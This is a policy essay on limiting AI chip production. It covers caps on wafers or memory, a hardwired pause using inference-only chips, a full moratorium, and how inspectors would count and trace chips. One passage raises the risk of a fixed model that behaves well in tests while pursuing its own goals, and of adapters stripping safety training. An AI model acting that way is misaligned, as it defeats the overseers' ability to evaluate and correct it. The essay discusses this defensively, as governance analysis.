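A moderate cap on advanced processors might not reduce AI chip production at all. Suppose 12 of 100 wafers go to AI chips and 88 to phones, laptops and other products, and the authority cuts the total to 88. AI companies could probably outbid phone makers, because processors account for only about 13–14% of what the four designers spend on components, according to Epoch AI. Doubling the price of processors would therefore raise the component cost of an AI chip by about 14%. If the designers paid that, they would keep their 12 wafers and leave 76 for everything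 else, 14% fewer than before.

The authority could instead cap only the wafers meant for AI. MIRI's notes to the draft treaty suggest that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. But packagers add the memory after the processor leaves the fab, so inspectors at the fab would have to rely on the circuit design.

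A cap on the memory used in AI chips would avoid the bidding problem, because AI companies already buy nearly all of it and have few other buyers to outbid. It would also restrict the most expensive part of the chip. Memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Phone and laptop makers might even benefit, since memory makers could use some of the freed capacity for ordinary memory.

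Designers would look for ways around a memory cap, such as using slower graphics memory or putting more memory on the processor itself, which takes up expensive silicon. The resulting chips would probably be worse for training at first, but a lasting cap would give companies a strong reason to improve them. A limit on advanced packaging has a similar weakness, because a chip without stacked memory may not need it. The advantage of limiting packaging is that one company, TSMC, does almost all of it, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Memory still seems the best place for the cap, with packaging records as a check.

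The authority would also have to decide what the cap measures, because a cap on the number of chips would allow more computing power as chips improved. Alexander mentions that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. If the price of a chip stayed the same, each new chip would have about 1.4x the computing power of last year's, and after five years the same number of chips would provide about 6x as much. The authority would have to cap total computing power or memory capacity, or refuse to approve faster designs.

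Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, proposes a limit on how densely manufacturers pack transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. His reasons are energy use and easier market entry for new companies. The idea would not transfer well to AI safety because, as he notes, graphics processors have been much less densely packed than ordinary computer processors, so a density limit could affect laptops before it affected AI.

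### One order, from wafers to chips

Suppose a designer asks to make 100,000 AI chips, each with two processor dies, which are small rectangles of circuitry on a wafer. Each wafer has room for 60 dies, and the company reports a yield of 70%, meaning that 70% of the dies work. These numbers are illustrative because companies keep their real yields secret.

The order requires 200,000 working dies. Each wafer should provide 60 × 0.7 = 42 of them, so the authority approves 200,000 / 42, or about 4,760 wafers.

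If the yield is really 80%, each wafer provides 48 working dies. The same 4,760 wafers then produce about 228,500 dies, enough for about 114,000 chips, which is about 14,000 more than were approved.

The surplus as a share of the order is the true yield divided by the reported yield, minus one. Here that is 80/70 − 1, or about 14%, whatever the size of the order. Even a gap of one percentage point between the two yields matters, since a true yield of 71% would give about 1,400 extra chips.

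This can happen without dishonesty, because yields usually improve as a fab gains experience with a design. The authority could deal with it by approving wafers in batches. If the fab started with 1,000 wafers and inspectors counted 48,000 working dies, the remaining 152,000 dies would require about 3,170 more wafers instead of 3,760.

Memory orders provide another check. If each chip uses eight memory stacks, the approved order justifies 800,000 stacks, and the surplus dies are of little use without another 112,000. But a company could store the dies until it got the memory, and would be tempted to if it expected the cap to end.

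Rejected dies need rules too, because a die that one customer rejects may be good enough for another. Makers often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower product. Scher and colleagues propose that members treat broken or surplus AI chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, and that nobody be allowed to salvage parts from them without permission. An authority that approved individual orders would have to extend these rules to loose dies.

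### Production quotas for controlled drugs

The United States has capped production of some medicines for more than fifty years. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides each year how much of each Schedule I and Schedule II drug manufacturers may make. Schedule II contains medicines with a high risk of abuse, including oxycodone, an opioid, and Adderall, an amphetamine for attention disorders.

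The DEA estimates how much of a drug the country needs for patients, research, exports and reserve stocks. It considers past sales, inventories and forecasts from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It then divides the total among companies, with separate quotas for making the raw drug and turning it into pills. Companies can ask for changes during the year. This system is close to contracted production, except that the DEA approves yearly amounts rather than individual orders.

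Drug production quotas have had mixed results. In the early 1970s officials moved amphetamines into Schedule II and used quotas to cut legal production by roughly four-fifths, so a cap can reduce output. But the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA had let the oxycodone quota grow by about 400% between 2002 and 2013, as overdose deaths rose. The law required the agency to meet legitimate medical needs, and doctors were writing more prescriptions. An AI authority that judged the need for chips by the number of orders would make the same mistake.

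When officials and doctors restricted prescription opioids, some users turned to heroin and illegally made fentanyl. Illegal production is less of a worry for chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes secret fabs for frontier AI chips as infeasible today because of the fabs' size and complexity. Smugglers would have to get their chips from licensed factories.

Quotas also have a reputation for causing shortages, but the cap does not seem to have been the main cause of the Adderall shortage that the FDA announced in October 2022. Many patients blamed the DEA, while the FDA had originally cited manufacturing delays at one company, Teva. In August 2023, the two agencies said that makers of amphetamine medicines had sold only about 70% of what their quotas allowed for 2022 and could have made about a billion more doses. The DEA was defending itself, and a large national total does not prove that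 every company had enough quota.

For other shortages the evidence is less favourable to the DEA. In September 2024 it raised the quota for lisdexamfetamine, the drug in Vyvanse, by about 24% after a long shortage, partly to cover exports. The old limit had probably left little room. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2015 that the DEA had set quotas late for years. The GAO could not tell whether the delays had caused shortages, partly because the DEA's data were unreliable.

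A chip authority could avoid late decisions and bad data if it had enough staff, but it could not prevent all shortages. The DEA tries to set its quotas high enough for every legitimate patient, but a cap meant to slow AI would have to stay below what legitimate buyers want, or it would have no effect.

Licences for nuclear material are closer in purpose, since they guard against a catastrophe, but they limit what each holder may have rather than the national total. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses companies to hold set amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium for specific uses, and the companies have to account for the material. Some of it always sticks in pipes or ends up in waste, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap in the accounts is suspicious. They would face much the same problem with chip makers, whose yields are uncertain. Finished chips are easier to track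 than uranium because they can carry serial numbers. But a licence for 1,000 AI chips would cover more computing power with each new generation, a problem that doesn't arise with plutonium.

The nuclear system also offers a model for Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

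### Ordinary regulation, and where the comparison stops

Some readers of Plan A called its chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that they resemble the rules for controlled medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and keep records. The medicine rules annoy doctors and patients and occasionally contribute to crippling shortages, but they have not produced a police state. He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. He expects the chip rules to make the business about as irritating as the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries, and to raise prices by perhaps a few percent.

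The comparison with regulated drugs is convincing for registration, inspection and licensed buyers, but less so for a cap on production. Alexander's example of a cheap regulated drug is Xanax, at $14 for a month's supply, but Xanax is in Schedule IV and has no production quota. Its price shows that paperwork can be cheap, but not what limiting output would cost. Plan A also includes software that would eventually let either the American or the Chinese government stop the chips from working, which has no equivalent in Xanax production.

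The simplest objection to a cap is that it would raise prices. If buyers kept spending the same amount in total, cutting output by a fifth would raise the price of a chip by a quarter. Supporters can reply that a cap slows AI down by making computing expensive, but hospitals would pay the higher price too. Unless the authority auctioned the permits, the extra money would go to the chipmakers, and Nvidia might profit from being regulated.

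A cap would worsen an existing shortage of AI chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats every chip exported to China as one fewer for American companies and allies. The authority could reserve some chips for medicine and public research, as drug quotas allow for reserve stocks, but it would have to guess a year ahead how many those users would need. A low guess would make hospitals wait, while a high one would leave a surplus that somebody would try to resell to an AI company.

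Favouritism is a bigger danger when officials choose between buyers than when they only register them. A company with friends in government might get its order approved in a week, while its competitor waited for months. American robot makers already have to describe their factory plans when they ask for an exemption from a rule whose stated purpose is security. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would help. An auction would leave officials with less to decide, but it would favour the buyers with the most money.

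Permits would usually go to one of the existing giants. Large companies can also afford lawyers to prepare their applications, and basing permits on past purchases, the easiest method, would lock newcomers out. AI chips are already an oligopoly, but that is not much comfort. Reserving a fixed share of permits for new companies would be more useful, as would public computing for researchers. CNAS wants Congress to give much more money to the National AI Research Resource, a programme meant to provide such access. But each exception would complicate the cap and create another category that large companies could exploit through subsidiaries.

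The objection about state power partly concerns ordinary people's computers. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten builds home machines from old server parts and worries about having to register them, or about hardware with built-in locks. Alexander answers that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device cannot contain one. But chips get cheaper as they age, so Plan A's rule that resales need permission could eventually affect hobbyists like this reader. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside the monitored facilities. That much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025 and should be enough for most hobbyists.

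Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the controls they propose. They argue that the present course is worse because whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed them could gain unrivalled power, and control might rest with as few as one to ten people. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. Their argument depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect, and someone who doubts that would see only the new powers. With a cap, these powers would be considerable, because a government that decides who gets AI chips can also decide which companies can compete in AI.

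## Stopping production of chips that can train new models

A government could avoid some of these choices between buyers by regulating what AI chips can do. Factories could make any number of chips for running finished models, but none that could train new ones.

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper in October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, and in a Mint article written with the economist Barry Eichengreen, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They want to stop production of "training-capable" chips, which are practical for training new frontier models, as Nvidia's data-centre chips are. "Inference-only" chips would run existing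 models but would be impractical for training.

### The steps of the plan

1. The United States and China agree to pause the training of frontier models, on condition that each can check on the other.
2. Factories stop making training-capable chips.
3. Inspectors register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody trains frontier models on them.
4. Factories start making inference-only chips.
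5. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones become available.
6. The pause lasts about ten years, or longer if training methods improve slowly.
7. A few internationally governed "scientific preserves" may keep training-capable chips for research that is declared and transparent.

Holliday says the paper studies only a pause that both countries want. The United States could also stop alone, which might get China interested, but it could not do so for long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and says its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. China does not seem eager to pause. Its researchers are resisting American companies' calls for a slowdown and want targeted safeguards instead, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). A pause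 might also keep China in second place because, according to Fithian, the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

The halt in step 2 would rely on the concentrated supply chain. The Mint article proposes controls on training-capable chips, EUV machines and rare earths. Shipping one EUV machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so smuggling one would be difficult. ASML and its only mirror supplier, the German company Zeiss, are in countries allied with the United States. Including rare earths would give China some leverage of its own, because it refines most of them.

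Step 3 is probably the weakest. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges it much easier to track new AI chips than those already sold, and Fithian concedes that researchers are still developing the verification tools. In the meantime, the plan would depend on a rule much like one in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would require companies to use all their computing power for inference. The AI Futures Project's rule would apply to existing hardware immediately, but officials would have to keep checking that companies obeyed it.

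The new chips are supposed to make most of this checking unnecessary. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His worry is reasonable as long as officials have to monitor how people use their chips. If the chips could not train models, an inspector could examine the design at the factory and would have much less reason to monitor the owner afterwards.

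The plan would also avoid most of the hardware overhang, because companies could not switch inference-only chips to training when the pause ended. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses the five-year pause in Plan A, growth in computing power during a pause shortens how long an agreement can hold. Under a hardwired pause, the world could keep adding inference chips without this problem, provided they were useless for training.

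The scientific preserves would need limits on their size. Specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 take far less computation to train than frontier language models, so a site for that kind of research could be much smaller than a frontier cluster. A larger site would support more kinds of research, but its host government could seize it and start training a frontier model.

### What training needs from a chip

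To train a language model, a program gives it some text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This calculation is called the forward pass, and inference uses only forward passes. In training, the program then compares the prediction with the real token and works backwards through the model to calculate how much each weight, or adjustable number, contributed to the error. After this backward pass, it changes the weights slightly and repeats the process with more text.

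The table gives common rules of thumb for a large language model:

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations per weight, for each token | About 6 | About 2 |
| Memory per weight | About 16 bytes with a standard method, plus stored intermediate results | Often 1 byte or less, plus a record of the conversation |
| Precision of the weights | High enough to register tiny changes | Often only 16 or 256 possible values |
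| Links between chips | Thousands of chips have to combine their results at every step | One chip or a small group can answer alone |
| Changes to the weights | Constant | None |

A model with 100 billion weights needs about 100 gigabytes of memory for inference at one byte per weight, but 1,600 gigabytes for training, not counting intermediate results. Developers spread training over many chips, which need fast links to exchange results. A designer could make a chip that is bad at training but still good at inference by leaving out these links and the extra memory and precision.

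The designer could also leave out many of the chip's arithmetic units. A chip generating text spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, because it has to read them again for every new token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a graphics processor's arithmetic units run at less than 10% of their capacity during text generation. A chip with far fewer of these units could generate text nearly as fast but would be very slow at training.

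Before it generates anything, however, the model has to process the user's prompt. It can process thousands of tokens at once, which requires a lot of arithmetic. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how chip companies have begun to split the two jobs between different chips. Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025 and now uses its own graphics processors to handle prompts and Groq's chips to generate the output. AMD has a similar arrangement with Cerebras, which makes giant chips. These systems are good at inference, but half of each system is chips that can train models. To replace those, inference-only chips would have to process prompts too, and a chip that can do enough arithmetic for long prompts is closer to one that can train.

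A designer also cannot simply remove the backward pass, because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, as the forward pass does. If owners can load any matrices, they can probably use the chip for training, though perhaps very slowly. Some training methods need only forward passes. They change the weights at random and keep the changes that help. These methods waste computation, but they work on any chip with changeable weights.

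### From weak chips to fixed models

The US government has already tried to separate training from inference by limiting chip performance. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and it complied with export rules aimed at training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* calls the chip a significant gap in those rules because it gave China good hardware for inference. The H20 can also train models, though more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, so a buyer can compensate by using more of them.

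Chips sold for inference are usually flexible as well. OpenAI and Broadcom designed one called Jalapeño, and in an interview introduced by Tom's Hardware (2026), OpenAI's Richard Ho rejects the idea that it works best only with OpenAI's models. This flexibility is sensible engineering, but a regulator would want inflexible chips.

Holliday suggests chips that run only models that have passed safety standards. Each chip could check a digital signature before loading a model, much as a phone checks an app. Anyone who bypassed this check or stole the signing key would then have a general inference chip, and attackers would have ten years to try.

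A stricter option is to build the model's architecture, meaning its pattern of calculations, into the circuits. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that does this but still allows weights to be loaded. The strictest option fixes the weights as well.

| Design | New models it could run | How it could still help with training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI chip | Any | It can do all the work |
| Chip with reduced arithmetic, such as the H20 | Any that fit in its memory | It can do all the work slowly |
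| Chip locked to approved models | None, unless somebody breaks the lock or steals the key | It can produce training data with approved models |
| Fixed architecture, loadable weights | Any with the same architecture | It can produce data with a model that is still learning |
| Fixed architecture and weights | None | It can produce data with one old model |

### A chip that contains one model

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has already built a chip of the strictest kind. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights. AI Central's *Hardwired* explains that ordinary AI chips use roughly 90% of their energy moving data. In the HC1, a single transistor both stores four bits of the model and performs the multiplication, so the chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. A card with one chip draws about 200 watts.

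The speeds below are for a single user. The last two rows are for different and more capable models, so they show what speeds customers get today rather than how good the chips are.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 17,000 | The company's own figure |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | About 1,900 | AI Central |
| Nvidia H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 230 | Calculated from Taalas's claim to be 74x faster |
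| Cerebras | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | AI Central's *Cerebras* |
| Anthropic's standard service | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 40 | SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* |

Nobody had published an independent test of the HC1 when AI Central wrote about it. Its speed would also help AI agents less than it might seem, because they often wait for other software. The HC1 could produce 8,500 tokens in the half second it takes to load a web page. Techzine notes that such delays become the main bottleneck once a model is fast enough.

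The larger uncertainty is whether the method works for frontier models. The HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that ordinary equipment can print, and holds 8 billion weights. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, each holding a different part of the model and connected to its neighbours by fast links. A more advanced manufacturing process would reduce the number. Such a system seems feasible, but it would be much more complex than a single card in an air-cooled server.

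Few customers today want a chip that will be obsolete within months. *Exstill* calls fixed weights a poor trade for the small models it studies, because the models change every few months while their jobs stay the same. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday reply in the Mint article that a pause would remove this disadvantage, since no better frontier model would be coming. They are probably right about the incentive, but companies would need to believe the pause would last before they paid for the designs, and they would have little reason to believe that early in the pause.

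### Building new models with inference

Inference-only chips cannot change a model's weights, but much of the work of modern training does not involve changing them. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to make many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers also use inference on existing models to generate synthetic training data for new ones.

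Suppose a developer generates k attempts and trains on one of them. By the rules of thumb above, each token of training data takes 2k operations per weight to generate and another 6 to train on. Inference chips could then do 2k / (2k + 6) of the arithmetic, which is 84% with 16 attempts and 97% with 100. Someone breaking the rules could therefore do this stage of training with about a sixth as many training-capable chips with 16 attempts, and about a thirty-fourth as many with 100. Their first, much larger round of training on ordinary text would need as many chips as before.

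How useful an inference-only chip is for reinforcement learning depends largely on whether developers can load new weights onto it. Reinforcement learning works best when the latest version of the model makes the attempts, so the developer has to load the new weights after each update. This is possible on a chip with loadable weights if the architecture matches, but a chip with fixed weights can only produce attempts by the old model. A developer could still use the best of these attempts to train another model elsewhere, but could not repeat the cycle with the improved model on the same chips.

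Holliday argues that inference-only chips would prevent both people and earlier models from training new models. That is true of the step that changes the weights, but the chips could still supply data to a hidden cluster that can train, so the plan also requires retiring old chips. An evader would still need a large cluster to get ahead of today's frontier, but the calculation suggests that inspectors should worry about somewhat smaller clusters than they would if all other chips were idle. It would help to lock chips to approved models and limit how much output each customer can buy.

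#### More capability without training

A finished model can also become more capable by attempting a problem many times. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Repeated attempts work well when a program can check the answers, as it can for many hacking problems. Running 100 attempts of 5,000 tokens each, one after another, would take about three and a half hours at 40 tokens per second, but half a minute at the HC1's speed.

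*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that repeated sampling, long reasoning and software that organises the model's work can give frontier-level ability to models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It also considers when the boundary between training and inference would disappear. For instance, if a model could learn new skills by writing itself notes, a chip that protected its weights would be a weak safeguard.

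A hardwired pause would therefore slow the growth of AI's abilities but not stop it, and would do nothing about abilities that models already have. The models that attacked Hugging Face would be just as dangerous on inference-only chips, and possibly much faster, so the choice of which models to approve may matter more than the chip's design.

### When the approved model turns out to be faulty

People who run software models can replace a bad one within hours. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish article about Taalas, warns that nobody can correct, adjust or replace a model built into a chip without making a new one.

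This is slightly too strong because, according to AI Central, the HC1 has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour. An adapter could correct bad habits or add a specialised skill. It could also remove the model's safety training, which researchers did cheaply with Llama 2 Chat. A regulator would have to either allow only officially approved adapters, which brings back the need for a lock, or ban adapters and lose the easiest way to fix a fault.

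A model fixed in 2028 would know nothing about 2035, but this would be tolerable because people could give it recent documents with each question. A security flaw would be worse, since anyone who found a way to make the model ignore its rules could use that method on every copy for the rest of the pause. The worst case would be a model that behaved well in tests while pursuing its own goals. Officials would then have to disconnect the chips and throw them away.

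To limit the damage, the authority could approve several models from different developers and start production in small batches. It could also keep some chips with loadable weights in reserve and let a scientific preserve train corrections for the next batch. These measures cost money and weaken the guarantee somewhat.

Keeping a model for so long has one safety benefit. A robot maker that updates its model every month never accumulates enough operating hours to show that any version rarely fails. A fixed model would keep accumulating hours, and researchers could study it for years. Chips like the HC1 might suit robots with a narrow job better than data centres. ETN likewise recommends them for industrial and embedded uses where the task rarely changes.

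### The gap before the new chips arrive

A new AI chip usually takes a couple of years to design, and factories then need months to make it in quantity. Fithian accepts that inference-only chips would take time. Until they were available, everyone would have to use the old chips.

Existing chips could probably meet the demand for inference for a while. *AI inference needs new hardware*, a blog post by the chip company Normal Computing, cites a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that inference would take up two thirds of AI computing in 2026. Stopping all training would free the other third. If a fifth of the remaining chips wore out each year, 64% would be left after two years, slightly less than the two thirds needed for inference. This assumes that demand stays constant, which it has not so far. Even without growth, a delay of three or four years would cause a painful shortage.

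Governments would be tempted to keep the old chips running longer, or to let factories make one more batch. Setting the retirement dates in advance would help, but only if replacements existed by then. Paying for the replacement designs before the halt begins would be safer, since companies have little reason to develop them while frontier models keep changing.

### Halting AI chip production altogether

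A blunter proposal from February 2026 would stop the production and sale of new AI chips for data-centre training clusters, with no inference-only replacement. Nvidia sells the same platform for training and inference, so in practice the moratorium would cover most data-centre AI chips. It would rely on export controls for EUV machines and agreements about chip fabrication. A hardwired pause would look much the same for its first couple of years, because the replacement chips would not exist yet.

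The moratorium would be easier to enforce because inspectors would only have to check whether a factory was making AI chips at all, not whether a clever engineer could use a new design for training. Barnett and colleagues likewise rate verified fab shutdowns as much closer to ready than checks on the control mechanisms in new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* also describes a complete halt as feasible in the worst case, because so few companies are involved.

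*AI breakout time* suggests starting with ASML, because one company is easy to supervise and a $400 million sale is easier to trace than a $40,000 one. But stopping production of its EUV machines would mainly prevent new fabs. Existing fabs could keep making AI chips with their current machines, so a halt to chip production would have to cover those fabs directly.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez targets the other end of the supply chain. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes a pause, it would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. On its own, a ban on American data centres would leave foreign fabs free to supply data centres elsewhere. David Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher who supports stopping AI, argues for targeting the chips in *The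 midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026).

The moratorium becomes much more expensive than the hardwired pause over time. If a fifth of all AI chips wore out each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would be left after five years and 11% after ten. Even if they all ran inference, they would provide half of today's inference capacity after five years and a sixth after ten. Owners would take better care of their chips, and more efficient software would get more work out of each one. But hospitals, weather forecasters and scientists would be competing for the remaining capacity, and the February proposal itself allows for a cost in the trillions of dollars.

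### What a pause would cost

The companies building AI have committed hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that it will keep growing. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $700 billion, most of it for AI infrastructure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. It adds that nobody can undo the part already built, and that the rest is priced on the same assumption that AI will develop quickly.

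Under a hardwired pause, most existing data centres would keep earning money from inference until their chips were retired. People could keep using ChatGPT and Claude as they do now, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* argues that we are nowhere near making the most of today's models. Spreading them through the economy could produce years of growth. This is a good reply to the claim that a pause would make AI worthless, but a weaker one to investors who were counting on much better models. Many of them would lose money, and some data-centre loans might not be repaid.

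Ten years without better models could mean ten years without medicines or materials that those models would have helped to discover. This would be the largest loss, though it wouldn't appear in anyone's accounts. Preserves might recover some of it, especially where a small specialised model is enough. Whether the rest is worth giving up depends mostly on how likely one thinks the next few generations of AI are to cause a catastrophe, since a moderate chance of one would outweigh even very large economic gains.

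The losses would also be uneven. Makers of high-bandwidth memory could lose their best customers to chips that do not use it, such as the HC1, and South Korea would probably ask for compensation before agreeing. The moratorium would hurt these companies faster, and it would also hurt packaging plants and chip designers.

New competitors could not train a rival frontier model. The Mint article warns that developers with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their position. The authority could regulate prices or approve openly published models that any chipmaker could use, such as the Llama model in the HC1. Without such measures, these developers could become rich enough from a pause to lobby for extending it, whether or not training new models had become any safer.

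## Counting new chips and finding existing ones

A limit on production works only if somebody can tell when a factory exceeds it. For new chips, inspectors would mostly check the records of a few companies. Chips sold before the limit are harder to track because millions are already in use around the world and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Balancing a chip factory's books

Each stage of AI chip production creates records. At the fab, inspectors could compare the number of wafers with deliveries of raw silicon and the machines' logs, then count the dies that pass testing. Memory makers would report how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory they shipped, and to whom. The packaging plant would give each finished chip a serial number. Server makers and data centres would scan that number, so the authority could trace the chip to the building where it runs. *How to Catch a GPU* describes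 a similar chain of checks, from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility.

The records come from different companies, often in different countries, which makes them hard to falsify together. Memory records are especially useful because nearly all high-bandwidth memory goes into AI chips. Suppose the authority approves a million chips that each need eight memory stacks, or 8 million stacks in total. If the memory makers shipped 9 million, the extra million would be enough for 125,000 unexplained chips.

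Some of the extra stacks will have an innocent explanation. Packaging plants ruin some and keep others in storage, so the full balance is:

unexplained stacks = opening stock + deliveries − stacks in finished chips − scrap − closing stock

If the stock in storage stays the same, the answer depends on how many stacks the plant ruins:

| Stacks ruined in packaging | Good stacks, out of 9 million | Left over after a million chips | Chips these could supply |
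|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 million | 1 million | 125,000 |
| 5% | 8.55 million | 550,000 | About 69,000 |
| 10% | 8.1 million | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| 11.1% | 8 million | None | None |

Each percentage point of waste accounts for 90,000 memory stacks, enough for about 11,000 chips. A plant that reported 6% waste when the real figure was 5% would therefore have enough spare memory for a sizeable cluster. To address this, inspectors could count the scrap before the plant destroyed it.

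Comparing several balances narrows the estimate further. Suppose the fab's records leave enough dies unaccounted for to make 60,000 extra chips, and the memory records leave enough stacks for 69,000, but the packaging lines had time to assemble only 15,000 more chips than they reported. The known plants could then have made at most 15,000 hidden chips, although someone might have stored the remaining parts for later.

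At any time, fabs will have made more processors than have shipped in finished products, because a processor leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the product ships. A supply chain that delivers a million chips a year therefore has roughly 300,000 in progress at any moment. Inspectors would have to count these too, preferably on the same date at every company.

Inspectors can check the chips in a data centre by sampling them. Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of them are somewhere else. If an inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 100 chips were somewhere else, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding one missing. Sampling works only for registered chips, however, and an owner may never have registered the chips they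 want to hide.

In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, MIRI argues that fairly minimal monitoring of a few key suppliers would be enough to prevent secret supply chains after a halt. Under a cap of a million chips, by contrast, inspectors would need much better records to notice that 11,000 were missing.

### How many missing chips matter

How dangerous 11,000 missing chips are depends on what someone could train with them. William Fithian, who co-wrote the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

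The size of a training run is the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed the run really uses, times its length. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. If each chip can do 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the run uses 40% of this for five months, or 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.3 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

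OpenAI probably used faster chips than the H100, so the real figure may be higher. Either way, fewer chips of the same kind would take proportionally longer. A twelfth as many chips, about 8,300, could do the same computation in five years instead of five months.

Someone with 8,300 hidden chips would have to run them until the early 2030s to match a model from 2026. Fithian and his co-authors write in Mint that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They add that whoever commandeered so many chips would have to convince the world that they were being used for something else, such as inference.

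This is less reassuring for an agreement that sets its limit below today's frontier. The proposals listed in *How to Catch a GPU* forbid training runs above very different limits, from 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues to 10^27 in Aguirre's plan. The same formula gives the number of H100-class chips that could reach each limit in five months:

| Size of the run | Chips needed for five months |
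|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 190 |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 1,900 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the Astra estimate) | About 100,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 190,000 |

Lowering the limit from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP would mean that inspectors, who could otherwise ignore almost everything smaller than a giant data centre, would have to account for clusters that fit in a few shipping containers.

### The chips already sold

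*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although Epoch was looking for sites that it could verify from public sources. An authority with legal powers could find many more by asking. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is still about ten times as many as Astra's training seems to have used, but they probably have many owners, few of whom are hiding anything.

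Smuggled chips are a bigger concern. The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by CNAS. It gives a median of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Together, 10,000 chips would take about four years to repeat the Astra run, while several hundred thousand could repeat it in weeks if someone gathered them in one place.

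Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, plays down the problem. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the company said in October that the diversion the authorities and the press had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be true of the known cases, but it doesn't show how many others went undetected.

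#### Tax records and sales records

Most chips should be easy to trace through tax and sales records. Fithian points out in Nautilus that AI chips are expensive capital goods. A business that spends $10 million on computers will report the purchase to the American tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. The manufacturer and distributor also have records of the sale, so an investigator can compare those with the tax filing.

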